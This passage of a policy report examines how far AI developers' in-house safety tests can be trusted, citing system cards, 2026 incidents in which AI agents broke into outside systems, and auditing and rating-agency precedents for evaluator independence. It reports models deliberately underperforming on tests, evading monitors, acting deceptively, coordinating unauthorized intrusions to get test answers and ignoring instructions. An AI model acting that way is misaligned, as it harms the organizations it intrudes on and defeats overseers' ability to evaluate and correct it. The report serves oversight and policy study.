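The *Boyle* defense doesn't depend on the type of agreement, so a prototype agreement would not rule it out. The first condition is harder for an AI supplier to meet. The Court explained that if the military orders a stock helicopter by model number, it has made no decision about the hatch, and the manufacturer gets no protection. A general-purpose AI model is close to a stock product. Nobody specifies how it should respond to each request, and often nobody could. A developer would have a better argument if the government had approved a precise requirement that caused the harm, such as a maximum refusal rate. How courts would apply the defense to a trained model is unsettled, so a developer's lawyers could not safely promise that it would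 work.

All three rules reward a supplier for telling the government, but none requires it to tell the soldiers who use the model or the civilians who use a similar one.

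## Judging how far in-house safety tests can be trusted

The developer's own staff do most of the testing for faults, and they have the best access to the model. But they also make choices during testing, and each one can change the result even if no one falsifies any data.

### The choices inside a test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, is detailed enough to show where those choices arise.

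OpenAI chose which dangers to test for and which tests to use. It retired three hacking tests, two biology tests and two tests of hidden instructions, mostly for good reasons. Recent models had scored almost perfectly on several. In one biology test, some unfinished versions of the model inferred from the name of a software variable that only one of five answers was correct. Replacing a test can hide a trend, but OpenAI limited this problem by also running the new biology tests on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It still tests for the kind of fault in the hypothetical e-mail case. Astra resisted hidden instructions in 99.79 percent of attempts, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor.

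Testers also decide how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability. A model that refuses to answer looks harmless, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. They also choose how to count refusals. On a test of troubleshooting biology experiments, Astra scored 48 percent, or 63 percent after an adjustment for refusals. Both figures were above OpenAI's threshold of 36 percent, but if the threshold had been 55 percent, the result would have depended on which figure was counted.

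Astra scored zero on one of the retired biology tests, while Sol, an older and generally weaker model, had scored 7.6 percent. The test had known flaws, but an auditor should still ask why the stronger model did worse. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected.

Then someone has to set the threshold. For the highest level of biological risk, OpenAI used four tests:

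| Biology test | Threshold | Astra's most capable result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a virus shell will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which cells a coronavirus can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus and its host evolve (lower is more capable) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary and said they were difficult to set for the last three tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the last test. Astra missed three of the thresholds by a wide margin, so a somewhat stricter panel would have reached the same verdict. An auditor with limited time should look at the virus shell test, where a threshold of 0.5 would have reversed the result.

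Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group then makes a recommendation on the release, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. The recommendation is worth asking for because comparing it with the decision will show whether the leaders followed the advice.

The last choice is what to publish and when. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also removed a chart, saying this would reduce confusion, and later corrected some health scores after finding a configuration error. OpenAI recorded these changes in a public change log, which is good practice. But a customer who signed on launch day had relied on the earlier version, so buyers should keep a dated copy.

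### How firms have used their discretion

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labeling this first release experimental, and published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card about six weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which Google denied. When a card is late, people use the model for weeks without being able to find out how well it was tested, though the delay doesn't prove that the tests were poor or that nobody ran them. A procurement officer can avoid this by making delivery of the card a condition of payment.

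Firms can also test many versions and publish the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions there, and the site let developers publish only the scores they chose. Large developers also got more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 percent. In their experiments, training on such data improved results on a similar test by up to 112 percent. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could test models before release.

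If 27 equally good versions of a model take a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score will on average be about 20 points above that version's true level by chance alone. Chatbot Arena measures what users like, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. A developer is right to release the version that seems safest, but it should then test that version again on new questions and publish the second score.

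Outsiders have also found gaps in the systems developers use to monitor their own models. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities when it stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents in a pilot exercise. METR also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models. OpenAI had invited METR to do the testing, which suggests it was not set on hiding its weaknesses, but its own staff had either missed the gaps or left them open.

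### Tests that cost the firm money

In-house tests have also led OpenAI to delay its own products. In August 2026, after internal tests, the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had already stopped some frontier training for two weeks after its agents hacked another company in July, and it didn't restart one large training run until August 28. OpenAI's main rival, meanwhile, insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on at full speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

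In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

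OpenAI looked for deception in a model, reported finding it and called off a launch because of it. This is the best evidence that in-house testing can work, because no customer wants a deceptive model, whereas a finding of dangerous hacking ability at least shows customers how capable a model is.

Two circumstances may have made the decision easier. After the summer's incidents, regulators and reporters were watching OpenAI closely, so a hidden fault was more likely to come out. The delay also turned out to be short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Shelving a model would be stronger evidence if nobody were watching and the firm had no replacement nearly ready.

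### Who learned of the break-ins first

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside computer systems during testing. These incidents are a rare chance to see how quickly developers notice a serious fault and how soon they tell anyone.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack over several days. According to Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), the agents were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it did too.

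Anthropic learned of three break-ins by its own models only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check old records. Months earlier, a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one break-in and planted malware in another.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a security test in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, explains that the model was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. It guessed passwords in one case and used login details it found online in the other two, and stopped when it recognized that the companies were real. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, says it notified the developers concerned in late July. Google says it contacted the affected companies, but it confirmed the incidents publicly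 only on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German website, May | Unclear | September |
| Google's model, three companies, May | Irregular told developers in late July | September 18, after a press report |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, June and July | Hugging Face; OpenAI says it did too | July |
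| Anthropic's models, three organizations, months before disclosure | Anthropic, on rechecking old records | July |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models in a UK government test, July 25–28 | The government testers | August 4 |

The fastest dated disclosure came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its findings a week after testing ended. According to its paper, quoted by Willison, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two of its tests. The lapse also shows that outside testers, like developers, can lose control of a model.

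Freedman and Hadfield, who support a bill to license outside verifiers, argue that no independent institution would have discovered the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents if the companies had kept quiet. That claim is too strong for the OpenAI incident, because the victim noticed the attack, but it seems right for Anthropic's break-ins, which went undetected for months.

The developers' openness about break-ins is only modest evidence that they would publish a bad test result that nobody outside could see. A break-in is fairly likely to be discovered because the victim may notice it and complain, but a bad score on a biology test has no victim.

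Responsibility was also unclear in some of these tests. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, including how internet access should work. If a developer hires a contractor to run a test, an auditor should find out who was supposed to monitor the model and who had to report an escape.

### What the European Commission has done

The European Commission can investigate developers under the EU's AI Act and, since August 2, 2026, fine them up to 3 percent of yearly sales. In October its AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

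As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open investigations in December or January. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing. If it doesn't, regulators would have little authority over testing, which is when these models did their damage.

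The Commission is also looking into the German case, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report. A developer may therefore have told a regulator about a fault that the public hasn't heard of, so an auditor should ask for reports sent to regulators as well as published ones.

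### In-house and outside results on the same model

GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because OpenAI and several outside groups tested it.

Outside evaluators broadly support OpenAI's conclusion that Astra reached the company's Critical level for hacking, which means, for example, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The institute had not planted a way in, but it had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that the network had no defenders and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

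OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as slightly more dangerous than outside tests by Irregular suggested. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges against real systems, up from 17 percent for Sol, but none in the top "Elite" tier.

The picture is different for alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Twenty-five days after the release, on September 28, the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target gets from someone else.

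Both findings can be true, because a model can behave better on ordinary coding and worse on hacking tasks. But a bank that read only the overview would have expected Astra to stay within bounds more reliably than Sol, whereas AISI found the opposite for one dangerous kind of behavior. OpenAI did publish other unwelcome results, including that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers tell it to try.

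One model is too few to establish a pattern, but in this case the in-house tests were reliable on how capable the model was and less reliable on whether it would stay within its instructions. An outside tester with limited time should probably check its adherence to instructions first. AISI's network results came out three months after Astra's release, too late for anyone who had to decide in September.

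### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has gone further than AI in letting a manufacturer's staff approve its product, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the closest precedent for how this can fail. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new plane, so the law lets it delegate some checks. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, who reported directly to the agency. Under the newer one, called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorized the company, which chose the employees who would check designs on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, managers therefore supervised the people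 who were supposed to act for the government.

The House transportation committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) on the plane describes Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, conducted two years before the first crash. Of those who responded, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and considered the outcome catastrophic. The usual assumption was that a pilot would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees with delegated authority knew about the result, but Boeing did not report it to the FAA, and the rules did not clearly require it to. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, so a finding that MCAS was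 hard to handle could have been expensive.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA now approves each employee who does delegated work and assigns its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with those employees' work face civil penalties, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must review critical design features before it can delegate work on them.

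The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganized the unit in ways that left less opportunity for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. It also found that senior managers and other employees described the company's safety culture differently.

Letting a company do some of its own safety checks isn't necessarily a mistake. The FAA relied on such delegation for decades while flying became much safer, and in September 2025 it again let Boeing issue some of the certificates that clear individual planes to fly. But in-house testing at AI companies starts from a weaker position, because the testers generally owe a duty only to their employer. Boeing's approvers felt pressure even though they had a legal duty to the FAA.

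### Signs of a trustworthy test

An auditor can check most of these signs from documents the firm should already have.

- **Rules set in advance.** The firm wrote down its tests, thresholds and release conditions before it saw any results, and can explain each later change. In a weak test, the threshold appears for the first time alongside the score.
- **Serious effort.** The testers used a version that doesn't refuse, gave it good tools and many attempts, and investigated suspiciously low scores.
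- **The right version.** They tested the model that customers actually get, on questions that played no part in choosing it.
- **Protected testers.** Nobody responsible for the launch date decides the testers' pay or their place in a layoff, and their written advice is on file.
- **Prompt publication.** The system card came out no later than the model, and gives the number of trials and a dated list of changes.
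- **Outside results.** At least one outside group repeated an important test on the same version and was free to publish a different answer.
- **Bad news with consequences.** At some point a test has delayed a release or stopped one. If a firm's tests have never done either, its models may be unusually safe, but its tests may also be too easy.

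## Deciding who may act as an outside evaluator

An outside group can repeat a developer's safety tests and still depend on the developer for money, computing power or access to its next model. Financial auditors have long faced the same problem, and most of the US rules they follow date from the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron kept debts off its books by using partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for it. Andersen partners met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen,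 had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Soon after the meeting, Andersen took him off Enron matters because Enron had complained about him.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients.

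The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was about 0.6 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, but the lead partner and his Houston office depended on Enron far more than the firm did. A cap on the share of the firm's income from any one client would not have caught this. If an AI evaluator says that a developer supplies little of its income, a regulator should also ask how much the team doing the tests depends on that developer.

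### The Sarbanes-Oxley rules, applied to AI

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling a client eight named kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuation, internal auditing and the design of financial software. Much of the list follows from the principle that auditors should not check their own work. Other services, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the client's audit committee.

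By the same principle, an AI evaluator should not judge a test it designed, a safeguard it helped build or a safety framework it helped write. Evaluators do get asked for this kind of help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which describes practices among the industry body's member developers, lists three jobs for outside assessors. They can check the developer's tests, test the model by their own methods, or add expertise to the developer's own team. The third job is consulting. A biosecurity group that writes a developer's virus test should not later vouch for that test, though it could still review the developer's work on another danger.

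A ban on evaluators consulting for the firms they assess has to cover every role an integrated firm plays. An evaluator paid to help the cloud division win customers or the defense team prepare a bid is earning consulting fees from the firm it assesses. US audit rules already treat a client's affiliates as part of the client.

The Act also requires the lead and reviewing audit partners to leave a company's audit after five years. A frontier developer can release several models in one year, so a lead evaluator could grow close to its staff much sooner, and two or three years would be a more sensible limit. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms, and requiring AI developers to change evaluators would be even harder to manage because there are so few.

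Under the cooling-off rule, an audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The equivalent jobs at an AI firm are the head of safety, the head of testing and whoever approves launches. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, which would also cover employees who leave a developer to audit it. An integrated firm could get around a narrow rule by hiring the evaluator into its data center business, so the rule should cover affiliates, and preferably large partners too.

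The Act makes an audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Its members must be directors who take no other fees from the company and have no affiliation with it. An AI firm's equivalent should also exclude directors who work for a partner that hosts the model or owns shares in the developer. The Act also requires the audit committee to let employees raise accounting concerns in confidence. A tester whose manager had hidden a result could use a similar channel.

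### Who audits the auditors

Before 2002, American accountants largely reviewed one another's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced that system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that writes audit standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. No more than two of its five members may be certified accountants, and most of its money comes from a fee on public companies.

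The threat of inspection may make auditors more willing to report bad news. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that did not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

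The PCAOB still exists in December 2026, but its position has weakened. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, fired the board's chair in July 2025, while House Republicans wanted to dismantle it (Appel, 2025). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the biggest audit firms (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, down 9.4 percent (King & Spalding, 2026, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*). In August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

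The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has dropped a safeguard that AI firms might have copied. A 2024 standard would have required audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients to appoint an independent outsider to review how they judged their own quality controls. Some firms struggled to find qualified people, according to Ho in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism over implementation*. Logothetis argued that the reviewer might hesitate to challenge a firm that chose, paid and could remove them. The board's investor advisers wanted to keep some form of independent challenge. One board member, George Botic, voted for all the amendments but doubted that the cost was a serious problem for the five largest firms. The SEC approved the amended standard on November 2, and it takes effect on December 15, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of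 QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. Logothetis's objection applies equally to an AI firm that appoints its own outside safety adviser.

Other rules from the Enron period may change too. In May the SEC proposed exempting most listed companies from an outside audit of their financial controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). It is also reviewing the independence rules, though its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denies any plan to weaken them. The Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders* reports that a proposal would come in 2027 at the earliest. A procurement officer who borrows the independence rules for an AI contract should write them out in full, because a reference to "SEC independence rules" could mean something different in two years.

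### Whether consulting fees corrupt audits

Congress acted mainly because of the scandals. The statistical evidence is mixed, partly because researchers can't see whether an auditor gave in to a client and have to measure something else.

American companies began publishing what they paid their auditors in February 2001, which gave researchers data from just before the ban. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the figures for about 3,000 companies. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services showed more of two signs that managers had manipulated profits: unusually large accruals (the part of profit that rests on accounting estimates rather than cash) and profits that just met or barely beat analysts' forecasts.

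DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied more than 1,000 companies in financial trouble and checked whether the auditor had warned that the company might not survive the coming year. Auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to give the warning. DeFond and colleagues suggested that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

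Both results could be right. An auditor can let a generous accounting estimate pass at little risk because estimates are a matter of opinion, but a missing warning looks terrible if the company goes bankrupt six months later. Later work weakened the case against consulting. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, found that the result on accruals depended on how researchers adjusted for company performance. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no clear link between companies having to correct their published accounts and two of the services Congress had banned, internal auditing and the design of financial software. Companies that spent more on tax advice from their auditor made fewer corrections. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A Review of Archival Auditing Research*, concluded that most studies find little sign that consulting makes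 audits worse, though it can make investors trust them less. DeFond had also worked on one of the two original studies.

These findings should be less reassuring to AI regulators than to accountants. Auditors can lose their license and be sued by investors, while an AI evaluator risks little beyond its reputation. A bankruptcy also exposes a bad audit, but a fault that an AI evaluator played down may never be discovered. Many judgments in AI testing, such as how to interpret the 6 leaks in the hypothetical e-mail case, resemble accounting estimates more than bankruptcy warnings.

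### The terms proposed for AI

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, and his colleagues have made the most detailed proposal. Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits and helps set standards for them. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that AVERI doesn't perform audits itself, so it has no audit clients to please. But some of his coauthors work for groups that could win auditing contracts, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

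The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The independence rules get stricter at each level.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Who may audit | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One group or small team; standard disclosure of conflicts | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Accredited groups with cooling-off periods, varied income and disclosed contract terms | Problems in systems it didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
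| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the firm | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new ways to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible. AAL-1 has the lightest independence rules and relies most on what the company tells the auditor, which makes it a poor fit for an integrated firm that may gain from not looking for faults. A regulator who can only get an AAL-1 audit should still ask for the cooling-off periods and disclosed terms of AAL-2, which are a small burden compared with the extra access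 that AAL-2 requires.

Under the equity rule, a lead auditor may not directly own shares in the audited company and must disclose indirect stakes, such as those held through an index fund. Everyone else on the audit must disclose any shares they own. Lead auditors should probably also sign their findings, partly to discourage them from acting as a front for a subcontractor with conflicts of interest.

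The rule needs extending for integrated firms and partnerships. Under the proposal, someone who leads an audit of Claude while owning a large block of Amazon shares has an indirect stake and need only disclose it, even though Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. It would be safer to treat a large holding in a major partner like a holding in the developer. Shares in a competitor matter too, since they give an auditor a reason to find fault.

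Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. An AI auditor that worked only for the seven firms in the earlier map, and earned the same from each, would get 14.3 percent of its fees from every client, which is above the 10 percent limit but below the 15 percent one. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit. Whatever the limit, an auditor should also publish a combined figure for firms that own stakes in each other. If Anthropic supplies 8 percent of its income and Google 9 percent, each share is below 10 percent, but together 17 percent comes from companies that would lose money if Anthropic delayed a model.

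Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators, and Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* advertised the launch event at which it would release its first standard, AEF-1. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped write AEF-1, describes how it follows the standard:

- It sometimes takes money from a developer to cover the cost of a test, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses the funding in its public reports.
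- It asks for a version of the model without safety filters, and reports publicly if its access was inadequate.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports.
- It shows the developer a draft so that the developer can point out confidential information, but the developer can't remove unfavorable findings.

An outside evaluator should be able to publish its findings without the developer's approval. In August 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. The disclosure let readers allow for the possibility that OpenAI had softened the report, but they couldn't check whether it had.

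AEF-1 is voluntary, and the evaluators who follow it helped write it. Before 2002, accountants regulated themselves in roughly the same way. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee AI auditors. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious. It says outside assessments can complement a developer's own tests but can't replace them, and that assessors should get only the minimum information they need. It also says a developer's own staff can take part in open-ended testing if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that run the main tests. Brundage and colleagues disagree, because even a separate internal audit team works for the company. Accounting practice supports their view, since large companies have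 internal auditors but must also hire outside ones.

The Forum is right that access creates risks, because a careless assessor could leak a model's weights or instructions for making a weapon. But if the developer alone decides the minimum level of access, it can influence the result. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that access shapes an evaluator's whole method. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records.

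### Four difficult cases

Cloud credits from the firm being tested should count as funding from that firm, valued at what the evaluator would pay for the same computing elsewhere. For example, an evaluator that receives $3 million a year from donors and $1.5 million in credits from the integrated firm it tests gets a third of its resources from that firm, even though it receives no cash from it. The firm should also grant the credits for a fixed period, with no right to cancel them after a bad report.

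Credits carry a second risk when the developer owns the servers, because its engineers may be able to read the test questions and train the next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on evaluation material without consent. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private so that it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the others. Running the tests on another company's cloud would avoid the problem, but a developer may reasonably refuse to move its weights off its own machines. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but so far only with small systems that customers don't use.

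An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still want early access to its unreleased models for other research. Dependence on this access can be stronger than dependence on fees, because a donor can replace lost fees but only the developer can supply its next model. Financial auditing rules offer little help here, since public companies have to give an auditor access. The best available fix is a separate research agreement with a fixed end date that requires the developer to give a written reason for withdrawing access. The evaluator should disclose this agreement in its report. Without such terms, a regulator should get a second opinion from a group that doesn't need the access.

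**Former staff who own shares.** Many of the people best able to test a frontier model used to build one, and their employer paid them partly in shares. Under the equity rule, they can't lead an audit of that company while they hold those shares. Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. That seems fair if the task is to measure how well a model resists hidden instructions, but not if it is to decide whether the result is acceptable. Selling shares used to be difficult because most developers were private, but stock market listings make it easier. A lead auditor with shares in SpaceX or Anthropic will soon have little excuse for keeping them.

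**Grants from the firm's investors.** Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic and are among the largest donors to AI safety research. Outside evaluation depends heavily on philanthropy, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls unpredictable and insufficient, so an evaluator that refused all such money might have to close. Such a donor may want tough tests even if they cost him money. The timing and size of the grant are better guides to his influence than his motives are. A five-year grant he has already paid gives him little influence over this month's report. A grant that makes up half the budget and comes up for renewal just after the report is a good reason to choose another evaluator. Money from a cloud partner that sells the model deserves the same suspicion as money from the developer.

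### Too few people without ties

If a regulator applied all these rules strictly, it might find nobody to hire. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organizations can do this work well, and that few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding every expert who owns shares would leave too few auditors. Accounting still has this problem after more than two decades. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* that Hohl described a company whose audit committee complained that the independence rules left it no choice of auditor.

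The shortage of evaluators without ties to developers is worse for some jobs than for others. Plenty of virologists and network security experts own no AI shares and have never worked for a developer. They can judge whether a model's answers would help an attacker, even if someone else has to run the model. A regulator can therefore save its strictest rules for the person who sets the scope, decides whether the evidence is good enough and signs the report. Specialists with ties can do the technical work under that person, as long as someone without ties repeats the test on which the conclusion depends. Government testers such as the AI Security Institute don't need fees from developers, but they need access to models and can have political reasons to stay on good terms with a firm.

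If every available lead evaluator has serious ties, the regulator can still accept one, but it should publish its reason and set a date to review the decision.

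## Choosing who selects and pays the evaluator

Bans on consulting and cooling-off periods remove many of the ties between an evaluator and a developer, but the biggest one remains if the developer still picks and pays the evaluator. Bond issuers have picked and paid the agencies that rate their bonds since the 1970s, and economists have measured the effects.

### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

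A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, with AAA as the top grade. John Moody published the first public ratings in 1909, and for about sixty years the agencies made their money by selling manuals of ratings to investors. In the early 1970s the largest agencies began charging the borrowers instead, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. The reason for the change is not settled, but a popular theory is that fast photocopiers let investors share the manuals without paying.

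By the 2000s the agencies were also rating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools many loans or mortgage securities and sells the income in slices. Losses hit the bottom slice first, so an agency could give the top slice an AAA rating even if the pool contained risky mortgages. The bank usually needed particular ratings before it could sell any slices. A 2009 draft of Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* explains that banks could run the agencies' software for free before asking for a rating. A bank that disliked an agency's answer could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

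Most CDO slices sold before mid-2007 had AAA ratings, but the agencies then began to downgrade them. *The Credit Rating Crisis* counts more than 2,000 downgrades of such products in November 2007 alone. Over the whole crisis, more than 11,000 downgrades affected securities that had been rated AAA.

The agencies may have misjudged the housing market along with almost everyone else, so the collapse doesn't prove that fees corrupted the ratings. Better evidence comes from cases where little changed except the incentive.

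### What the rating studies found

Moody's started charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) waited until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which eliminated the difference. The rise appeared only on bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

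However, the higher ratings may have been at least as accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by borrowers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, and interprets the higher ratings as better informed. One plausible reason is that a borrower tells more to an agency it has hired. An AI developer might likewise show more to an evaluator it chose. A regulator can make access compulsory to keep that benefit without letting the developer choose its evaluator.

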